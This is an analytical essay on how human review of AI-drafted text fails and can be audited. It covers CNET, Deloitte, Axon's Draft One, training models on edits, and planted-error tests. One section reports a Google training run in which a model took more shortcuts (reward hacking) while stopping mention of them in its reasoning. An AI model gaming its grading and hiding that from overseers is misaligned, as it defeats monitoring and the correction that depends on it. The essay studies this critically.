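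CNET also replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, CNET said that either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had failed to flag the copying. If CNET couldn't tell which, it probably had no good record of whether editors had run the check.

According to Futurism, an anonymous source told The Verge that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, knew before launch that the AI system made up facts and plagiarised. If so, the company was relying on its editors to catch problems it already knew about. In a statement to Vice, CNET said it was looking for further inaccuracies that its editors had missed, "as humans make mistakes, too".

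Readers had little reason to check the articles themselves. According to PBS, the byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that AI was involved.

#### A score for sounding human

In *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré describes leaked audio of a later Red Ventures meeting. Cameron Hurta, who managed the company's AI content, said a new version of the system would give every draft an "AI likeness" score to help ensure that the text "still reads human-like" and that nobody would tag it as AI. Harrison Dupré thinks the executives were mainly worried about Google's search algorithms. Christian had already reported a similar concern in *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content*.

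An editor who reworded a draft to improve this score would be making disguising edits. But the company announced the scores after the 77 articles came out, so they couldn't have caused the errors in those articles. At the same meeting, another executive, Lance Davis, promised that an expert board would fact-check every AI article. A spokesperson also told Harrison Dupré that CNET had made its AI disclosures more prominent. Red Ventures may therefore have wanted to avoid detection by software while still telling readers that it used AI.

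Hurta also said the new version would add source links to its drafts, which suggests that editors of the first articles had to find the sources themselves. Davis admitted that experts had reviewed only "most" of the AI articles on Bankrate, a sister site.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025. In August, Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and misspelled the judge's name.

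Deloitte explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. Near the end of the project, staff had used AI for two "publishing related tasks". They gave it a list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also had it shorten a summary of the court case.

Both tasks changed the content, though they sound like style edits. A model told to complete a citation may fill in a missing title or page number as well as adjust the punctuation. Someone reviewing the result as formatting might check only the punctuation and not the added details.

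Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter that it trained its staff to check AI output against source materials, and that staff had reviewed the output in this case. The review "corrected some errors", but not all. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if staff reviewed the output but did not fully follow the firm's own rules. Deloitte did not explain in either letter who checked the citations or how.

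#### Two ways to check a footnote

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the references before publication. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, which the department later released under freedom of information law. Nine were broken web links and three concerned page numbers. The official called them "initial formatting issues" and didn't present the list as a fact-check. The four works that a journalist first questioned in August had no links in the footnotes, so testing links couldn't have exposed them.

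After the journalist's questions, the department checked the references one at a time. Staff made a table giving each reference a verdict, notes and, if they had found the source, usually a link to it. They wrote "This report does not exist" beside one article. They also noticed misspelled author names, wrong dates and a Senate report credited to the wrong committee.

This was a much better review, though still uneven. The final report cited an Ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017 when it was number 2. The checkers flagged that mistake in three footnotes but marked the same reference "Accurate" in two others. The table records only whether each source existed, not whether it supported the sentence that cited it. But it shows which references the staff looked for and what they found, information that Deloitte's report did not provide.

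#### Correcting the references but not the claims

Deloitte's first corrections show why replacing a fake source with a real one isn't enough. Six footnotes had cited various pages of a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Deloitte replaced all six with the same book chapter, which she had co-written, and gave no page numbers. The list of corrections doesn't show whether the AI had garbled a citation to that chapter or someone had looked for a suitable source afterwards.

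Deloitte assured the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. After a review led by its chief risk officer, the firm told the department on 26 September that the court summary in the body of the report had also contained errors. It said that the report's findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, since much of the project was an analysis of computer code, but correcting the references could not prove it.

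The same letter lists "grammatical and structural edits" to make the text clearer. Deloitte sent the department a marked-up copy showing the changes, with the subject line "Not for distribution". Readers who had only the new public version couldn't tell the corrections from the edits for clarity.

#### What Deloitte disclosed

In a draft press statement of 22 August, Deloitte said that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources", but did not mention AI. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a senior official at the client department, replied that Deloitte had "at no point" attributed them to generative AI. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

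None of this shows that anyone edited the report to hide AI use, and on 22 August Deloitte may not yet have known what caused the errors. Still, its eventual disclosure seems incomplete. According to *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the client had agreed to AI for analysing code, and the revised methodology names that tool, a version of GPT-4o, and says Deloitte used it for "traceability and documentation gaps". When Deloitte listed its changes for the department, it mentioned disclosing this agreed use but not the work on citations, where the errors had started.

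Rishniw asked for the final instalment back, which was A$97,587.11, or about 22 percent of the A$440,000 contract. The Department of Finance later told the Senate that Deloitte had refunded it, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Another corrected version of the report replaced the September one on 3 February 2026, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't describe those corrections, so they may have been minor.

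### Axon's Draft One

Draft One writes police reports from a transcript of an officer's body camera audio. It doesn't analyse the video, so it can't describe anything that nobody said aloud. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) tells officers that they are responsible for checking the draft and adding what is missing.

The software puts placeholders where it lacks information, and an officer can't submit the report while any remain. The officer must also type their name under a statement, which by default says that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it accurately represents their recollection. But in one version of the product, officers can copy up to half of the draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

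Officers can see the transcript while editing and can usually play the footage. But if a department creates a new type of user account, users with that account type can't view the footage unless an administrator allows it, though they can read transcripts and use Draft One. Such an officer could compare the draft only with their own memory and the transcript it came from. Comparing it with the transcript wouldn't reveal a transcription error, because the draft would contain the same error.

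#### Measuring review by the amount of editing

Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This makes it harder to submit a report without reading it, but an officer can spot these sentences without comparing the report with the recording.

The other safeguard is a minimum share of words for officers to change, set at 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. A department can enforce the minimum or only recommend it. Deleted words count as changes, and so do words the officer only moved.

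Under this rule, Reviewer A, who changed 25 percent of the library paragraph and left both errors in, would pass at 10 or 20 percent. Reviewer B, who corrected both errors by changing about 4 percent, would fail at every setting. B could pass at 10 percent by also moving the sentence about staffing costs, which has 15 of the paragraph's 120 words, if the software counts all the moved words as changed. Because the rule rewards any rewording, a careful officer with an accurate draft would also have to make needless edits to pass.

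#### Whether anyone keeps the draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found from police records and Axon's manuals that Draft One kept neither the original draft nor later versions. Once the officer had copied the text and closed the window, nobody could tell which parts the AI had written. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

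That is a stated wish to limit the records that lawyers can request. It isn't evidence that officers reword their drafts to hide the AI, and Axon's default statement names Draft One. But a department can change the statement, and some couldn't find their AI-written reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each report. It searched for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

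Axon replied that officers must edit, review and approve every report, according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company also said that police had long kept only the final, approved report. EFF answers that an officer's rough draft has one author, while a Draft One report has two. That seems right, since a court may need to know whether a false statement came from the officer or the software. Axon's guide also doesn't fully support the claim that officers must edit every report, because it makes the minimum amount of editing optional.

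Axon told a Colorado police department that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions. It is unclear how many errors officers miss, and EFF says there is little evidence beyond anecdotes. The experiment in which most doctors missed each error in AI-drafted replies to patients is a reason for concern, but unlike those doctors, police officers have usually been present at the events they are reading about.

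#### California's SB 524

California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. According to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 524*, a report written even partly with AI must name each program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. This is a stricter promise than Axon's default statement, since an officer's honest recollection can be wrong.

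Police must also keep the first draft for as long as the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and any footage it drew on, according to a summary of the act in AGORA, a database of AI laws. California Penal Code section 13663 defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence". When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Axon's Draft One did not keep this draft, so departments would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it.

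Axon has responded with a setting that saves original drafts and lets a department download them. It planned the setting for December 2025 and describes it in a guide revised in March 2026. The setting is off by default, so departments elsewhere may still keep no drafts. Even when it is on, Draft One doesn't save the versions between the original and the final report.

An auditor who has both the first draft and the final report can check how many of the draft's errors the officer removed. If the recording contradicts four statements in the draft, and only one of them remains in the final report, the officer removed three of the four errors. An auditor with only the final report would see the remaining error but wouldn't know about the other three.

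The first draft doesn't always show where a detail came from, though, because officers can dictate or type extra details for the model to include before generating it. Axon doesn't store these details, and its log shows only whether the officer gave any. EFF gives the example of a report that says someone "made a threatening gesture". If nobody mentions a gesture in the recording, the officer may have reported it or the model may have invented it, and the first draft would look the same either way.

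### Promised review and actual review

| | CNET | Deloitte | Draft One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review promised | An expert editor fact-checks every article | Staff check AI output against sources | An officer edits and approves every report |
| What reviewers had | The draft, apparently without source links | The source list and the longer case summary | The transcript, their memory and usually the recording |
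| Errors that passed | Incorrect information in 41 of 77 articles | Invented works and a false quotation | No reliable count |
| Record of the review | Little sign of one | A general account in letters | A signature, and the first draft if the department saves it |

All three organisations promised that reviewers would check the substance of AI output, and the European Commission expects the same check from publishers that leave AI text unlabelled. The organisations differed more in which sources reviewers could consult. Deloitte's staff had the sources they needed to catch the errors, so access didn't guarantee that anyone would use them.

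As with Reviewer A's edits to the library paragraph, readers can't tell from the final wording of CNET's savings article why the mistake survived. The false figure would be published whether an editor carelessly approved the sentence after a glance or shortened it to "You would earn $10,300 in a year", either for style or to lower an AI-likeness score.

A text without errors isn't much better as evidence. Suppose that each claim in a draft is right with probability a, independently of the others, and that the draft has n claims. Suppose also that a reviewer who verifies the draft corrects every error, while one who doesn't corrects none. If v is the share of reviewers who verify, then the chance that someone verified a text in which every claim is right is

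v / (v + (1 − v) · aⁿ)

With ten claims and half of reviewers verifying, the result depends heavily on how good the model is.

| Chance that each claim in the draft is right | Chance that someone verified an error-free text |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 53% |

As models become more accurate, an error-free text becomes weaker evidence that its reviewer checked it, because the draft was probably right already. An auditor would also have to check all ten claims to know that the text was error-free. A table like the one the Australian officials made would be much more direct evidence of checking, including for the references that needed no correction.

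## What a model learns from reviewers' edits

A saved draft and its final version are useful to an auditor, and a developer can also train a model on them. If reviewers mostly changed the style, the model will mostly learn about style, whatever the reviewers' reasons were.

### How an edit becomes training data

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train a model on drafts and their edited versions:

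- **Imitation:** the model learns to produce the edited text.
- **Preference:** the model learns to favour the edited text over the draft.
- **Cost:** the edit distance counts as a penalty, so the model learns to write drafts that people edit less.

The preference method assumes that the edited text is better. Chakrabarty and colleagues make the same assumption for LAMP, their collection of edited AI paragraphs.

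The three methods treat an overlooked error differently. Imitation trains the model to write both of the errors that Reviewer A left in the library paragraph, because they are in the text it copies. The preference method mostly ignores them, because they appear in both versions. The cost method doesn't penalize them, because A didn't change them. It also scores a draft that nobody read as perfect, because that draft has no edits.

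Even a careful reviewer has little influence on accuracy under the cost method. Misra and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the draft. In the 120-word library paragraph, removing the chatbot style takes about 30 words of editing, a cost of 0.25. Correcting both errors takes 5 words, a cost of about 0.04. In their mathematical account, the ideal model adjusts the original model's probability of writing each draft:

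new probability ∝ old probability · e^(−c/β)

Here c is the amount of editing the draft is expected to get, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. Suppose β is 0.1 and two drafts start out equally likely. One sounds human but has both errors, and the other is accurate but sounds like a chatbot. After training, the draft with the errors is about eight times as likely as the accurate one, even if reviewers always fix the errors and the style.

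### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 AI drafts, each paired with a reviewer's edited version. In 900 pairs the reviewer only made the text sound more human, and in the other 100 the reviewer only corrected a fact. The developer uses these pairs to train a scoring model, whose scores will later help train a chatbot.

The scoring model gives a text s points if it sounds human and f points if it is accurate. A standard formula turns two scores into the chance that the edited version is the better one:

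P(edited is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(edited score − draft score))

Both s and f start at zero, so the formula gives 0.5 for every pair. The right answer is always 1, because the developer treats every edited version as better. Each pair therefore has an error of 0.5. The style pairs contribute 900 × 0.5 = 450 to the update for s, and the corrections contribute 100 × 0.5 = 50 to the update for f. With a step size of 0.004, s becomes 1.8 and f becomes 0.2.

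The scoring model now gives 1.8 to a human-sounding text that contains an error and 0.2 to an accurate text that sounds like a chatbot. These scores give the text with the error an 83 percent chance of being rated better, even though no reviewer in the example chose a false text over a true one. If training continues in small steps, that figure settles near 90 percent, because there are nine style edits for every correction.

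A text that sounds human and is accurate gets the highest score. The two goals conflict when the chatbot's likely answers achieve only one of them, or when the accurate wording is stiff and full of qualifications.

The example also makes the generous assumption that the scoring model can recognise an accurate text. Changing 40 to 14 was right for one library during one pilot, so the scoring model can't apply that correction to another town's figures, whereas it can lower the score of any document that contains "pivotal". Corrections could still teach a general habit, such as giving a figure only when a source contains it, but the developer would have to include the sources in the training data.

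A chatbot trained on the 900 style edits would also show fewer signs of AI writing in its first drafts. Mezeklieva's model imitated people's edits only while it had them as examples, whereas training would make the change last. Readers would then lose those signs as a warning, even in text that no reviewer had disguised.

### Labels and weights

The developer could make each correction count k times. With long training, the chance that the scoring model favours the human-sounding text with an error becomes

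900 / (900 + 100k)

| Weight of each correction (k) | Chance of favouring the text with an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 10% |

A large weight also magnifies mistakes. If a reviewer replaces a right figure with a wrong one, that pair counts 81 times too.

To use weights, the developer has to know which pairs contain corrections. Reviewers could label each edit as a correction or a style change and cite the source for each correction. They could also mark claims they checked and found correct, since those checks otherwise leave no trace in the training data. The developer could then train separate scores for accuracy and style, and reject any text with a low accuracy score, however natural it sounds.

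Recording reasons can take little extra time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people highlighted passages they liked or disliked in AI answers, ticked reasons from a list of 39, and chose the better of two answers. This took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for the choice alone. But these people were recording opinions, and finding a source for every claim would take much longer.

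### What experiments on edit training measured

CH-Wang and colleagues had the original model rewrite each disliked passage in turn, which produced 1,303 small revisions of 277 answers. They then trained the model to prefer each version to the one before it. Human judges compared its answers with those of models trained in other ways, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. The model trained on revisions scored 1,634, and one trained on ordinary choices between two answers scored 1,465. Given that gap, we would expect judges to prefer the first model's answer about 73 percent of the time, though the uncertainty is large. A model trained only to imitate the finished rewrites scored 1,377, no better than the model without further training, which scored 1,383.

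The judges gave one overall preference per comparison, so the ratings don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

Misra and colleagues tested their methods on summaries and emails. A second language model acted as the editor, following hidden preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The table gives the average editing cost after training, when the simulated editor enforced every preference.

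| Training method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Combining the two methods cut the editing of summaries by more than three quarters. The researchers didn't test the cost method, which they found hard to implement. They measured only edit distance, so a summary with an invented claim would count as a success if it had the right format and the simulated editor left the claim alone.

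These experiments show that models can learn editors' preferences. They don't show that accuracy suffers, because neither team measured it separately.

### Do raters still reward polish?

People who rate answers for AI companies have tended to favour long answers as well as confident ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues blame this verbosity bias for much of the redundant explanation and florid description in AI text. They studied models from 2024, and it is unclear how strong these preferences are among raters in 2026.

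Companies can't easily check raters' preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a preference typically has no "true label", because two careful people can legitimately disagree. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, raters agreed only moderately on which answer was better, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A company could wait to see how the trained model performs, but that result comes late and combines the work of many raters.

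A better test would give raters two answers, one in rough prose and one in polished prose, that make the same claims except for one that is false in the polished answer. If many raters still chose the polished answer, the company would know that its ratings reward style over accuracy.

Ratings can also drift towards a model's suggestions when people start from them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts in subjective tasks. Those who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for testing models, scores on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that tests its model against reviewed output could therefore overestimate how good the model is.

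### Paid human data that AI wrote

Companies and researchers pay people for answers and ratings because they want human judgement, but some of those people secretly use AI. In these cases the origin of a text matters even if the text is correct, since the buyer could have got a model's answer without paying anyone.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Cox also mentions the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse as developers train them on AI-generated text.

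Other contractors look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, overused long dashes and very fast work. Their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers are also told not to explain their suspicions, because it is "easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". A contractor who rewords a chatbot's answer and waits before submitting it is more likely to pass, so this screening probably catches careless users more often than careful ones.

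Data from humans isn't necessarily useful either. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Because a person made those ratings, they would pass any check for AI use.

There seem to be no public estimates of hidden AI use among the contractors who train leading models. The available figures come mostly from people who answer research surveys online:

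- In a survey of about 800 people on the research platform Prolific, described by Stanford GSB, the university's business school, nearly a third said they had used AI in some of their survey work.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports obvious AI involvement in up to 45 percent of submissions to one laboratory. It also cites a study in which up to 24 percent of workers used AI after researchers had asked them not to.
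- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online, and 44 had noticed AI use.

These figures measure different things. Someone who has used AI once may have written most of their answers unaided. The 44 percent is a share of researchers, not of answers. Researchers can also miss AI use or suspect it when there was none. Of the 44 who noticed it, 28 relied on a writing style that seemed AI-like, and only five used a detector.

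Six of the 44 researchers kept these answers in their data without any special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues also found that 38 of the 100 researchers had collected data to train machine-learning models, so AI text may well have entered training sets as human writing.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a more reassuring conclusion from a study by Prolific itself, that chatbots are not yet infiltrating surveys. But Prolific has a financial interest in that conclusion, and it studied participants whose earlier work it had judged reliable. The study also concerned chatbots that complete surveys themselves, not people who paste in a chatbot's answers.

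### When training hides a shortcut

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that made a problem less visible without removing it. A penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

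Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, but features of solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Those not mentioned in the model's output rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who tracked only the terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

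In a similar run where the penalty couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty is what made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. The rise in shortcuts might have happened even without the penalty. Google studied a small run that wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

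The case supports one part of the worry about disguising edits, that pressure on a visible sign of a problem can remove the sign and leave the problem. But a training penalty changed how Google's model behaved on later tasks, whereas a reviewer who rewords the library paragraph changes one document. The reviewer also knows which words they removed and can still check the facts, and deleting "pivotal" doesn't make the 40 percent figure more likely to be wrong.

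The two cases are more alike when a developer trains a model on disguising edits, because the training removes the signs of AI writing from future drafts. Even so, the word "pivotal" is weak evidence of an error, while a model's written plan to take a shortcut describes the problem directly. Google's safety staff would therefore lose much more useful evidence without the plan than a reader would without the word.

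## Review procedures that test the content

An organisation can ask reviewers to check facts as a separate task and to record what they checked. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, distinguishes "ceremonial" review, which is a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. *LAAF* warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent. It also notes that most independent evaluations of oversight used simulated conditions.

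Review done properly can remove many errors. *For the record*, an overview of voice technology in healthcare, reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

### Signing off each claim against a source

In claim-by-claim review, the reviewer lists the draft's factual claims, opens a source for each one and records the result. A full record for the library paragraph might look like this:

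| Claim | Source the reviewer opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot began in March | Council minutes | Correct |
| Evening visits rose by 40% | Door counter | Wrong, should be 14% |
| Most evening visitors study or use computers | Visitor survey (Harlan and Price not found) | Correct, source replaced |
| Extra staffing costs £18,000 a year | Library budget | Correct |
| The budget lasts until April | Library budget | Correct |

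Three of the five checks led to no edit.

What the reviewer sees next to each claim matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw three paragraphs picked by a search program, and the third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

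| What reviewers saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | About 41% |

The last column is a calculation from the published averages. If exactly 30 percent of answers are wrong, then

share of wrong answers caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

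Accuracy for the AI explanations was 80.8 percent, which gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 0.41. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people who accept nearly everything also accept nearly all the right answers. An organisation that tracked only speed and overall accuracy might therefore choose the design under which people missed the most errors.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI explanations. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each answer. A model that looked for faults might have helped them more. The three paragraphs also seemed to work less well than the full article when an answer drew on several parts of the text, though that difference could be due to chance.

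Highlighting doubtful claims helped in a smaller trial. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people AI answers about fictional company documents, which they could open with a click. Participants answered 78 percent of quiz questions correctly without highlights, 84 percent with them, and 88 percent when separate colours marked claims that contradicted the documents and claims that the documents didn't support. Adding written explanations didn't raise the score further (87 percent), but participants tended to rank that version as the most useful. In a follow-up with some deliberately wrong highlights, participants scored 79 percent where the highlights were wrong and 90 percent where they were right, although the questions also differed between the two cases.

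These results are a reason not to choose a review tool by how much reviewers like it. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians gave an average usability score of 86 out of 100 to a tool that links each sentence of a summary to its source. They also said it made checking easier, but an easier check may not catch more errors.

Claim-by-claim review is slow, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often drafts contain errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of a draft whose figures take nine lookups of three minutes each to check, or 27 minutes in all. If a missed error wastes ten hours, checking everything saves time when more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts contain one.

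A reviewer can fill in the whole table without opening any sources by copying the draft's own citations and writing "correct" in every row, and a chatbot could do the same in seconds. People's claims that they checked aren't much better as evidence. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, found that 86.7 percent of the people surveyed said they verify citations, while 41.5 percent admitted risky practices. Requiring reviewers to give the exact supporting passage makes faking harder, because someone else can look it up.

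A source can mislead even an honest reviewer. Doctors rated the answers in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. When most of an answer's raters thought a source supported it, the answer was still wrong about 7 percent of the time. The table also has no row for omissions, so to catch them the reviewer has to read the sources first and list what the text should mention.

### Checking facts before wording

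A manager can also keep the wording locked until the reviewer has finished the fact-check. When the reviewer's hours are fixed, this prevents rewording from using up the time needed for checking. The reviewer also checks the draft while any signs of AI writing are still there as a warning.

No published trial seems to have compared this order with the reverse. The closest work is *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a document evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before it shows them the AI's alongside it. That should stop the AI's verdict from influencing the reviewer's first judgment, but it doesn't address when reviewers should polish an AI's prose.

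A compulsory step doesn't guarantee better checking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

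The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and the "what if" group missed the most, but neither differed significantly from the control group. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants, looking for assumptions seemed to make feedback less accurate than in the control group. That analysis also reversed which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong. Participants rated the combined questions as more helpful than the assumptions questions alone, though the combination didn't significantly reduce missed errors either.

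A style edit after the fact-check can introduce new mistakes. Suppose Reviewer B approves "evening visits have risen by 14 percent" and a colleague changes it to "14 percent more people now visit in the evening". The edit keeps the number but changes the claim, because the same people may be coming more often. Software can list changed names, dates and figures, but a person has to compare the meaning of the sentences. A reviewer in a hurry can also click through the first stage to unlock the wording, and the timestamps would still show the right order.

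### Planting errors to measure a catch rate

Airports test baggage screeners on the job by adding images of guns, bombs and knives to the X-rays of real bags. The software records whether the screener notices and tells them immediately. An organisation could test reviewers of AI drafts in a similar way, by planting errors in the drafts. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, starts from a verified reference and introduces one known change. If the draft were a council notice, software would have to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed before the notice went out.

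Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate p is 12/20, or 60 percent. A standard formula for the 95 percent confidence interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96. Here that gives (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, so the interval runs from 39 to 78 percent. The reviewer might miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. If they caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50 and 69 percent.

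The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewer corrected six real errors in the same drafts, those drafts probably contained about 6/0.6 = 10, so about four remain. The two ends of the interval give a range of about two to nine.

Airport data show how many tests it takes to compare individuals fairly. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images weren't too easy. If reviewing text were similar, 20 planted errors would give

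(0.2 · 0.7) / (1 − 0.8 · 0.7) ≈ 0.32

so about two thirds of the variation between reviewers would be chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Few people who review reports will ever see that many planted errors. Managers would do better to pool the results and judge the review procedure than to rank their staff.

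#### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors can be too easy to spot. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 percent of the items. Screeners who did well on planted images also did better in these tests, but they found planted images more often than real items. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A planted sentence in a draft can also stand out if its style doesn't match the rest, as Draft One's absurd sentences do.

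Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. A real mistake may contradict another sentence or something the reviewer already knows, but someone who invents a plausible false figure may avoid both clues. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI reviewers caught more planted errors as the errors became more blatant. People probably do too, so a manager can raise or lower the measured catch rate by planting more or less obvious errors.

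Most tests of this kind insert false statements, but many real errors are omissions. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* found that omissions made up 76 percent of the errors in AI notes of simulated consultations. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of false statements but only 20 percent of omissions. Their catch rate for real errors would then be

0.24 · 0.6 + 0.76 · 0.2 ≈ 0.30

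which is half what a test with only false statements would suggest. Deleting important facts from some drafts would make the test more realistic. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, did this when planting 100 errors in psychology papers. AI reviewers together caught 93, and all seven that they missed were deletions.

The frequency of planted errors also matters. According to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), people who check a system that is almost always right tend to stop paying attention. Planted errors may keep reviewers alert, but their scores will then overstate how well they check in weeks without planted errors. Some experiments use much higher error rates. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), nine of every ten AI answers were wrong, so a participant could have scored 90 percent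 by rejecting everything.

If an organisation tests reviewers by planting errors in drafts, a reviewer could catch every error by flagging every claim, so the organisation has to count false alarms too. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors, or warn each other about them. And a reviewer who finds one may assume that the rest of the draft is fine.

### Keeping the first draft and an edit log

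An organisation can keep the first draft for auditors to compare with the final version, along with an *edit log* of each change. But a long log doesn't show that anyone checked the facts. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often turned paragraphs of AI-drafted notes into bullet lists, moved information to other sections and cut repetition. A clinician could fill a long log with these edits without noticing a wrong dose.

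The value of a log as evidence depends on how much more often careful reviewers produce one like it:

odds of checking after seeing the log = odds before · P(log if checked) / P(log if not checked)

A few recorded sources can be better evidence that a reviewer checked the facts than hundreds of changed words. In an invented example, half of all reviewers check the facts, and 60 percent of those who check and 50 percent of those who don't reword heavily. Seeing a heavily reworded draft then raises the chance that someone checked it from 50 to only 55 percent. If 80 percent of the checkers but only 5 percent of the others would log a supporting passage for every claim, seeing such a log raises the chance from 50 to 94 percent.

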